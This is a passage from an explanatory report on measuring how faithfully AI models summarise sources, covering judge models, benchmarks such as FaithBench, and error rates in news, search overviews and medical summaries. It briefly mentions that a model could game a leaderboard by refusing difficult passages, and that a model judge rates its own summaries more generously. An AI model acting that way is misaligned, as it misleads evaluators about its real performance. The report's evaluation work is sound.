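Coverage also depends on who chooses the key facts. Min and colleagues had GPT-4o list candidates, and three models voted on which to keep. A key fact had to fit a category that often appeared in human-written summaries of the same kind of document. For medical papers, the categories were research findings, disease descriptions, experiments, treatment and prevention. None was specifically for side effects, so the two kidney cases would count as key facts only if the models classed them as a finding or as part of the treatment. Two language-technology specialists preferred these lists to more general ones in 75% of comparisons, but neither was a medical expert.

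Faithfulness and completeness scores can differ widely for the same summaries. In Min and colleagues' English tests, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 87% for faithfulness and 53% for completeness.

### Model judges

A model judge needs no special training, only the two texts and an instruction. It can combine evidence from several sentences and recognise that "dummy pill" means placebo. However, Lamsiyah and colleagues note that model judges are costly, that their reasoning is hard to inspect, and that their verdicts can change with the prompt or from one run to the next. *FaithLens* (2025) describes one way to make the reasoning easier to inspect, a smaller detector trained to explain its verdicts.

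Tamber and colleagues compared judges with earlier detectors on four sets of human-labelled texts, mostly summaries. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful texts that a detector flags and the share of faithful texts that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o did best, averaging 77.4%, and the best small specialised detector averaged 73.5%. GPT-4o averaged only 73.0% when it checked a list of separate claims, although the prompt was also different.

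Min and colleagues compared faithfulness scores from four 2024 models with scores from human annotators. For English summaries, each model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.55 and 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more generously than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own more harshly. A leaderboard that uses a single model as judge could therefore favour or penalise that model's own summaries.

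### FaithBench and FaithJudge

Averages over ordinary summaries include many easy cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, put together a collection of hard ones. They took summaries by ten models from Vectara's public leaderboard, ran five detectors on them, and selected source passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, then marked every doubtful stretch of words. They used three labels:

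- "Unwanted" for contradictions, and for additions that are neither in the source nor true.
- "Benign" for additions that the source does not support but that a reader would accept, because they are true or sensible.
- "Questionable" for cases where people could reasonably disagree.

The 2024 version contains 660 summaries of 66 passages. Twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 44.9% and 57.7% on these summaries. GPT-4-Turbo did best, and GPT-3.5 did worse than guessing.

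This result is partly due to how the passages were chosen. When five detectors split three to two, two or three of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases will be close to 50% however well they do elsewhere. Detectors that were not used to select the passages, such as GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck, also scored below 58%, which suggests that the cases are hard in general. But the results do not show how often a detector errs on ordinary summaries, and newer models may do better.

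Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge to improve on these scores. Its prompt includes human annotations that give the faulty words, the related part of the source and the label. In the test on FaithBench, the prompt contained nine annotated summaries of an article, and the judge assessed the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, against 68.8% for the best method without examples. Both figures exclude the benign and questionable cases, so they are not comparable with the 2024 results.

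FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). Adding examples to the prompt mainly helped the judge catch more errors. A majority vote among several models did no better than o3-mini alone.

The improvement may not carry over to new documents. Models often make the same mistake about the same article, so the examples may help the judge spot those mistakes without making it better at checking summaries in general. The method also requires people to have already annotated several summaries of the article. That works for a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, but a hospital with a new trial report has no such annotations.

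### Errors in the human labels

All these accuracy figures treat the human labels as correct. After discussing their disagreements, FaithBench's annotators agreed fairly well on clear cases, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. Alpha fell to 0.58 when questionable cases were treated as a separate class. Before the discussion, when the annotators worked alone, it was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals can miss hallucinations.

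Min and colleagues found that crowd workers could more easily judge whether a summary included a key fact (alpha 0.79) than whether a sentence was faithful (alpha 0.58). An annotator checks a key fact by comparing two short statements, but checking a sentence may require searching a long document for evidence that is not there.

High agreement can also be misleading, because annotators who copy the same suggestion will agree whether or not it is right. For an earlier dataset called UniSumEval, annotators saw a model's verdict before giving their own. When two experts rechecked a sample of 624 sentences, 95% of the annotators' wrong labels matched the model's verdict.

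Min and colleagues replaced the single verdict with a debate. One model argued that the sentence was faithful, another argued that it was not, and a third reviewed both arguments and proposed a label. The annotators' balanced accuracy, measured against the experts, was 93%, compared with 80% for UniSumEval. The two datasets contained different summaries, so the debate may not explain the whole difference.

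Another weakness of labels for whole summaries is that they may reflect the average sentence more than the worst one. *Averaging Bias* examines four benchmarks that give each text a single label, which is supposed to follow the worst-claim rule. Five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judged each sentence separately. For all five judges, the labels on two of the benchmarks correlated more closely with the mean of the sentence verdicts than with the worst verdict. On the other two benchmarks, this was true for three of the five judges.

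The study then looked for texts labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. A person checked a sample of these sentences against the source.

| Benchmark | "Faithful" texts with a sentence flagged by all five judges | Checked sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |

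The 40% is the least informative of these figures. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions and other texts that are not summaries, and the software that split them into sentences produced many fragments. In a separate sample from this benchmark, a person could not label 54% of the "sentences" because they were fragments.

HaluEval labels the reference summaries that came with news articles as faithful without having annotators judge them. The 2% and 7% are therefore a better guide than HaluEval's 14% to what happens when people label summaries.

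The correlations could also arise because annotators overlook some errors. An annotator who applies the worst-claim rule but misses some errors will pass a summary with one error more often than a summary with four. The labels would then follow the mean even though nobody was averaging. In either case, a detector may score lower for correctly failing a summary with one bad sentence.

The same thing happens within sentences. In two datasets with human labels for each sentence, *Averaging Bias* reports that all five judges flagged a claim in 13.9% and 9.8% of the sentences labelled faithful. A manual check confirmed that the annotators had missed an error in 9 of 20 such cases. Two of these show certainty inflation. In one, the summary reported that a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source had only "the ayes have it". In the other, the summary stated that a city "will provide" land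 for housing, when staff had only recommended approving the terms.

### Harmless edits and changes of meaning

A faithfulness measure should give the same score when a summary's wording changes but its meaning does not. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six automatic measures on 711 human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, human-rights judgments and computer-science papers.

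The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, too long for most of these tools. For each summary sentence, the software therefore retrieved the most similar source sentences, with their neighbouring sentences, and scored the summary sentence against each of these snippets. It kept the highest score for each summary sentence and averaged these scores across the summary.

GPT-4o then rewrote the summaries in seven ways that were meant to preserve their meaning. Paraphrasing the legal summaries lowered the average score on AlignScore, one of the six tools, from 0.52 to 0.38. SummaC's average fell from 0.33 to 0.21, while MiniCheck's barely changed. Inserting an unrelated sentence from the source raised SummaC's average to 0.42.

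Scores fell most when GPT-4o rephrased statements as negatives, as in "not inexpensive" for "expensive". On the legal summaries, MiniCheck fell from 0.84 to 0.40 and another tool, UniEval, from 0.82 to 0.39. But many of these rewrites did change the meaning. One turned a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not learn from observations. An entailment classifier labeled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the originals, compared with about 5% or less for the other kinds of rewrite. No person had checked the rewrites, so some of the low scores were probably correct, and the results for paraphrasing are more reliable.

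MiniCheck gave the unedited legal summaries an average score of 0.84 and the unedited computer-science summaries 0.32, although people had written both sets. AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the software added the two neighbouring sentences on each side of the retrieved one. General statements that condensed much of a judgment or a story tended to score lower than specific ones. A score of 0.6 therefore means little by itself, and scores can be compared safely only when the tool, settings and kind of document are the same.

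A judge that passed every summary would be perfectly stable, so *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether a judge responds when the meaning changes. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and let T(x) be the text after an edit T.

S = the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x), for edits that should not change the verdict

R = the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x), for edits that should change it

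An ideal judge would have S = 1 and R = 1, while a judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. Chen and colleagues asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits ought to change the answer. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that S was at least 0.90. This gave an S of 0.945 but an R of only 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. They missed more changes to how certain a claim was than to how many cases it covered. Moving the cut-off could raise R, but the judges would then react to more harmless edits.

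Agreement with human labels may not reveal this weakness. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules based only on surface features of a text, such as its length, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% in MT-Bench, a set of human votes on chatbot answers. A judge can therefore match many of the labels without responding to what the text means.

### The paired audit

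*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether judges are more likely to approve a change of meaning when the text around it has changed too. The November 2026 test used 80 short English passages, each with one planted change. Forty of the changes were to possibility or necessity, 29 to frequency or quantity (such as "some" to "all"), and 11 to precision (such as "roughly" to "exactly").

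Each passage had two altered versions. The bare version differed from the original only in the planted change. For the reworded version, Gemma 4 31B rewrote everything except the altered sentence. Four models then decided whether each version preserved the meaning of the original, and the correct answer was always no.

The judges assessed the reworded versions a second time using a short checklist. They had to check every factual statement, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and reject any text that changed the certainty or added or omitted statements, even if the gist was the same. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved, out of those for which it returned a usable answer.

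| Judge | Bare change | Reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with usable answers in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist lowered them by 24.0 to 76.0 points. Five of the eight comparisons had too many missing answers to meet the study's own standard for completeness, but the missing answers could not have reversed the direction of any result.

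In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding." DeepSeek rejected the passage when this was the only change. It approved a version that was also reworded, and described the move from "often" to "always" as minor. With the checklist, it rejected the reworded version and cited the change of frequency.

DeepSeek had identified the change but judged it unimportant. The judges were originally told only to check whether the meaning was preserved, which could be taken to mean the overall message. So the checklist probably worked partly by setting a stricter standard and partly by directing attention to small words. It is hard to tell how often the judges identified a change but excused it. Qwen's explanations included both the old and the new qualifier for 13 of its 27 false approvals of reworded passages, but Gemma's included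 both for none of its 61.

The percentages do not estimate how often judges approve bad edits in ordinary use, because one annotator chose the passages, one model, Gemma, did all the rewriting, and the planted changes were artificial. Gemma was also one of the four judges and approved more altered passages than any other judge. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026.

A review of 24 reworded passages found that the rewriting may also have introduced another change of meaning in 20 of them. This makes the approvals harder to justify, but a judge with the checklist could also have rejected a passage because of one of these changes, without noticing the planted word.

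It is also unclear how many good paraphrases the checklist would lead a judge to reject. The only faithful versions in the test were the original passages with a heading added, which are much easier to recognise as faithful than a full rewording. GLM accepted 74 of 78 of these without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it.

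## How often do AI summaries get their sources wrong?

Published error rates range from under 2% to over 80%. According to Williams, a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written medical summaries. That year, journalists tested four chatbots on questions about the news and found some fault in 81% of the answers. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

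### Why the rates differ so widely

The unit counted probably matters most, because small error rates per sentence add up over a document. If each sentence in a 20-sentence summary of the falls trial has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The same texts would then have an error rate of 2% when counted by sentence and 33% when counted by document.

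The 33% figure assumes that errors in different sentences are independent. A hundred such summaries would contain 40 wrong sentences on average. If no summary had more than one of them, 40% of the summaries would contain an error. If the wrong sentences all fell in summaries that were wrong from start to finish, only 2% would.

The rate also depends on how serious an issue must be to count. The journalists who tested the chatbots could rate an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The 81% figure includes answers with either some or significant issues, while 45% of answers had significant issues.

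The studies also set different tasks. Some give the model one text to summarise, while others let it search for sources first, which adds ways to fail. The age of the model also matters, especially in medicine, where several studies tested versions of GPT-4 from 2023.

### Controlled summarising

Vectara's leaderboard tests the simplest version of the task, in which a model summarises one passage. The company replaced its original test set in late 2025 because the best models' scores had bunched together. The new set has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and they come from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are difficult texts, such as a technical manual on how the voltages on a chip's pins determine its start-up order.

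The prompt tells models to use only the passage, without inferring anything or using their own knowledge. Vectara leaves out of the error rate any passage a model declines to summarise. It reports separately how often each model answered, because a model could lower its error rate by refusing the difficult passages. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary below 0.5 as hallucinated.

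At launch, the rates ranged from 3.3% for the best model to over 10% for several reasoning models. They were generally higher than on the old articles, and they rose with the length and difficulty of the text. An increase between the two versions of the leaderboard therefore does not mean that a model got worse.

With this many articles, chance can move a rate near 10% by only about 0.7 percentage points either way. Detector errors are a bigger concern. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, a model that never made a mistake would score 3%, about the same as the best model at launch. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists rates for the other leaderboard, which uses FaithJudge, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. Neither leaderboard penalises omissions.

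### News

A chatbot that answers questions about the news has to find sources, choose among them, summarise them and link each statement to the right page. The largest test of this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions in 14 languages. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. The main percentages come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The broadcasters' own extra questions brought the total to over 3,000 answers.

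Journalists found a significant issue in 45% of these answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, because of its sourcing. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two. All four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

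The press release, the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), describes the 45% as how often assistants misrepresent the news. That is too strong, because the figure includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing link or too little background. The study's examples show faults at three different stages:

- **Finding a source.** When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. It cited a BBC article from 2006. The sentence may well be faithful to that article, which was almost 20 years out of date.
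- **Linking to it.** ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Pope Francis was elected in March 2013 and was the first pope from Latin America. The page it cited for this was the Wikipedia entry for Yle.
- **Summarising it.** Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking.

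Only the last of these is clearly an unfaithful summary. In another example, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during his appeal. The BBC's reviewer considered this unfair to the police because it made them look slower than they were.

The published categories mix errors from different stages. "Sourcing" includes both statements that the cited page does not support, which are unfaithful, and answers with no links at all. "Accuracy" includes both errors from misreading a page and errors from using an outdated one. Readers therefore cannot work out from the study how often the assistants summarised a source unfaithfully.

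Reviewers can compare direct quotations with the cited page word for word. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. In one case, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks.

Error rates varied widely by question, so a different set of 30 questions could have produced a very different average. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

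The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its results from the two tests can be roughly compared. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The earlier test used paid versions of three of the four assistants, so the comparison may understate the improvement. In October 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

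### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries Google places above its search results. Google says they generally don't hallucinate in the ways other systems might, because they draw on pages its search engine has found. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this by running 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, and got 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a model judge, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

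| Label | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A film director won a first Oscar, as a cited page reports | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. (a cited page gives that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | A film came out in 2024 (one cited page has 2023, another 2024) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a cited page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
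| Omitted | Tickets for a festival are on sale at AXS (no cited page mentions AXS) | 7.0% |

"Omitted" here means the claim is missing from the sources, so these claims are unsupported additions. Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, which gives 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine.

The true rate may be lower, because the software did not read social media and video pages, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because it counts claims as supported even when another cited page contradicts them.

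The rate could instead be too low because the study counts "vague" claims as supported. For example, it accepts the time of the 2025 ceremony as support for a claim about 2026, though that support is weak. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%, which is probably too harsh. Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 98. But they used the pages that the judge had matched to each claim, so they could have missed support on another cited page.

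Errors also seem to cluster in certain overviews. The overviews averaged about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11.0% chance of being unsupported, 22% of overviews with 13 claims would have no unsupported claims. The actual share across all overviews was 41.9%. Some of the difference arises because overviews vary in length and short ones are more often free of errors. But in 205 overviews fewer than half of the claims had support, which also suggests clustering.

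Part of the clustering comes from the method. For a search such as "weather today", Google takes its temperatures and wind speeds from a live feed. The software often read the cited weather pages hours or days later, when the figures had changed, so several claims in the same overview failed together. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, compared with 95% in health. Outside weather and other live topics, 18 of the 19 categories had pass rates between 86% and 95%.

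Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the claims matched them. Choosing more credible sources would therefore not be enough to fix the mismatches. Their sample leans towards news and entertainment, and more than a third of the overviews were about sport, so the error rate for everyday searches could differ.

### Medical records and clinical trials

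Doctors have compared AI summaries with patients' records in more detail. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise the doctors' notes from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and told them to add nothing. The notes were typically about 800 words long. Two trainee emergency doctors reviewed every summary.

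| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 36% | 10% |
| Unsupported addition | 64% | 42% |
| Omission of relevant information | 50% | 47% |
| **No error of any kind** | **10%** | **33%** |

GPT-4 made far fewer contradictions, but the difference in omissions could easily be due to chance. Its summaries were also about a third shorter, which left less room for both false statements and detail.

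The 42% probably overstates how often GPT-4 would add something in a real hospital. In the most common kind of addition (15 cases), GPT-4 filled a gap where a word had been removed from the researchers' copy of the note to protect the patient's privacy, in one case with "headache". A hospital's own notes would not have these gaps. In the next most common kind (11 cases), GPT-4 added specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, which would still happen with a hospital's own notes.

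Most errors were minor. A senior doctor rated each GPT-4 error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. In the worst, GPT-4 filled a gap by attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, although the diagnosis was migraine. In the other two, one summary left out that staff had raised a stroke alert, and another left out a patient's measured eye pressure.

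Omissions were also the main complaint in Kahl, Frieden and colleagues' *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026). Ten physicians in San Diego used a tool built into their hospital's record system to summarise recent patient records, and commented on 147 summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information five times. One summary did not mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised.

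One of the five errors misstated the severity of a disease. According to the physician's comment, a cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe", but the summary called it "moderate". The paper's discussion describes the reverse, a change from moderate to severe. If the comment is right, a doctor who relied on the summary could have delayed treatment.

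These counts are not error rates, because the physicians recorded only what they happened to notice, and invented information is easy to miss without opening the notes. The tool also ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, which in one case limited it to two notes. Current models accept far more text, so some of the omissions may have come from a limit that no longer applies.

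The 1.47% rate that Asgari and colleagues found looks much lower than the rates above, but it is a rate per sentence. They studied 12,999 sentences from 450 notes, or about 29 per note. If the errors were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain an invention, which is not far from the 42% in the emergency study. Williams reports that 44% of the inventions were major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. On the same assumption, about one note in six would contain a major invention. Both estimates would be lower if errors tended to cluster in the same notes.

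The evidence on clinical-trial summaries comes from 51 outputs that one annotator rated for Williams (not the Williams of the emergency study), with higher scores being better. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, although the prompt had prohibited outside information. Inaccurate figures were the next worst, with an average score of 2.29 out of 3. Selective reporting averaged 2.71, and some summaries made the results look more favourable than they were. With a single annotator and a three-point scale, these scores can rank the problems but do not show how often each one occurred.

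### Comparison with human writers

People also make mistakes when they summarise, and three studies compared human summaries with AI ones. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues' *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) tested the earliest model, GPT-4. Seven British primary care doctors wrote 70 fictional patient records. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both versions.

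The doctors' and GPT-4's summaries were about equally accurate, with the raters' comments identifying 12 errors in the doctors' and 11 in GPT-4's. In the one case that a rater called a hallucination, GPT-4 correctly wrote that the doctor had increased a diabetes drug but invented the reason, saying that the patient's control of the disease was getting worse. The doctor had increased the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the follow-up blood test had not yet happened.

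GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to leave out important information, but it included more unnecessary information. The raters agreed that a summary had no superfluous content in 92% of ratings for the doctors and 41% for GPT-4. These results are probably connected, since a writer who includes more will omit less. Overall, the raters slightly preferred the doctors' summaries, by 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10. The ratings were supposed to be blind, but the raters identified the author correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores.

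In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short review answering one clinical question, and three models answered the same questions using abstracts from a medical database. Other specialists on the panel then took a point off for each flaw. Correctness scores averaged 9.14 out of 10 for the specialists, 9.12 for Anthropic's Sonnet, 8.56 for Llama 3.1 and 8.16 for GPT-4o.

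Sonnet lost fewer points for fabricated content than the specialists, but the specialists lost the fewest for misinterpreting the literature. Reviewers ranked the specialist's answer first in 26 of 50 comparisons. With only ten questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the specialists and Sonnet. The scores also partly measure factuality, because reviewers could draw on their own knowledge of headache medicine, and a model could lose points if its search found the wrong abstracts.

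The newest models did worse than people in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared human-written reference summaries from five datasets with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources included very long documents, scientific material and European laws in 24 languages. Human annotators, who did not know which summaries came from models, ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On scales from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human summaries for coherence, which could explain why annotators often favour models in studies that ask only for an overall preference.

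This seems to conflict with Maynez and colleagues' finding that about three-quarters of the BBC's human-written summaries contained something the article did not support. But Liu and colleagues' main automatic tests measured factuality by checking claims against outside knowledge, so a true addition counted in the writer's favour. When they checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the models' average on only one of the five datasets, science news, where the instructions had invited explanations of technical terms. The human advantage therefore does not come only from measuring factuality instead of faithfulness to the source.

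Liu and colleagues argue that checking summaries against the source alone is unfair to human writers, because people usually add context on purpose while models tend to fabricate. This is a good argument when comparing who writes better summaries. It matters less to someone checking a summary against its source, because they have to look elsewhere to confirm either kind of addition.

Differences in the quality of the human summaries probably explain why GPT-4 matched doctors in 2023 but much stronger models fell behind people in 2026. The British doctors wrote their summaries after a median of seven minutes' reading, and the task is not a standard part of their work. Reference summaries are usually written for publication. Models may therefore be about as accurate as a busy professional but less faithful than a careful writer. Giving both kinds of writer the same documents would test this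 directly.

### Which errors are most common?

Contradictions were the rarest of the main faults in the studies that counted them separately. In Google's overviews, 2.7% of claims contradicted their sources and 7.0% were unsupported additions. GPT-4's emergency summaries had such additions about four times as often as contradictions. These results fit the explanation that models mostly copy what a source states and draw on their training for what it leaves out.

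It is less clear whether omissions or additions are more common. In the emergency study, 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had additions, and the difference would be larger without the additions that filled gaps left by redaction. Kahl and colleagues quote an omission rate of 3.45% from Asgari and colleagues, more than twice the rate of inventions. Zhou and colleagues' newer study of conversations also suggests that omissions are more common, since GPT-4o left out about 40% of the key facts while only about 4% of its claims lacked support. Williams found that additions were the main problem in trial summaries, but on much weaker evidence.

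Shemtob and colleagues found that GPT-4 left out less information than doctors did. GPT-4 could still omit information more often than it invents it, so their result isn't necessarily an exception.

Some of the disagreement arises because readers need different things from a summary. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied used one fixed prompt for every department. Emergency and primary care doctors look for different things in a record, so a summary could be complete for one and have a serious gap for the other. The two largest datasets, from Vectara and from Xu and colleagues, do not measure omissions.

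## Do models state findings more strongly or broadly than the source does?

A summary can claim more than its source does even when every name and number is right, by applying a finding too widely (overgeneralisation) or stating it too confidently (certainty inflation).

In researchers' tests, models often state findings more strongly than the source does, and often more broadly. Whether a model strengthens or weakens a claim depends partly on what the user asks for, and some recent models weaken claims when they revise a text for critical readers.

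### Three ways to broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader. Applied to the falls trial, they would look like this:

| Change | Narrower claim | Broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified to generic | 14 of the 100 people who took the drug fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo | Older adults who take the drug fall less often |
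| Past to present tense | People on the drug fell less often | People on the drug fall less often |
| Description to recommendation | People on the drug fell less often | Doctors should consider the drug for older adults |

A generic is a statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "most" or "14 of 100". "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children, and the reader has to decide which. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently, so a patient may take "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to mean something the researcher did not intend.

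Changing a result from the past tense to the present suggests that it holds in general, not just for the people in the study. A recommendation goes further, because it also depends on side effects, cost and the alternatives, which the study may not have examined.

In one of the study's examples, the original conclusion was that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and it added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

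### How often models broadened medical findings

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, testing the newest in March 2025. Most summarised abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. Two experts classified a text as "generalised" if any of its conclusions was generic, in the present tense or a recommendation. A third coder, who did not know who wrote each text, checked 100 of them and agreed well with the others (kappa of at least 0.79).

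The newer models summarised 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these already contained generalisations, which left 80 that a model could broaden. The table shows how many of the 80 each model broadened under three prompts: a plain request for a summary, a request to work "step by step", and a request not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
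| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

The paper's main figure, that the three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from the same data. The paper subtracts the few summaries that were narrower than their abstracts from those that were broader, then divides by all 100 abstracts. As a share of the 80 abstracts that a model could broaden, the range is 36% to 91%.

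The Claude models had the lowest rates of overgeneralisation, and the study found no significant difference between these models' summaries and the original abstracts. This does not show that the Claude models do not overgeneralise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened only four fewer abstracts than ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee count among the models that overgeneralise.

The study's results are also mostly about medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were already generalised, so a model had little left to broaden. Four older models, given the plain prompt, each produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of these abstracts. Nearly all the overgeneralising by these models therefore happened in medicine, where authors write more cautiously. The newer models summarised only medical texts.

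Asking for accuracy made generalised summaries more likely in every model except Claude. Across the whole study, it nearly doubled the odds of one (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the models may be like people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this. The prompt may also have led to longer summaries, which would be more likely to count as generalised because one broad sentence was enough. The analysis did not control for length.

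### Comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries of the 100 full articles that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The models' summaries did, and they were also more likely to generalise than the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

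The paper describes this odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio doesn't measure how many times more likely something is. Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. ChatGPT-4o generalised in 65 of its 100 plain summaries of them, which gives odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86. The odds ratio is therefore 7.4, although the summaries generalised only about three times as often as the abstracts.

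The odds ratio of 4.85 is an average across models that varied widely. Two-thirds of the 600 article summaries came from versions of GPT-4, whose odds ratios relative to experts were between about 2 and 6.5. The odds ratio was much higher for the newer models, at about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

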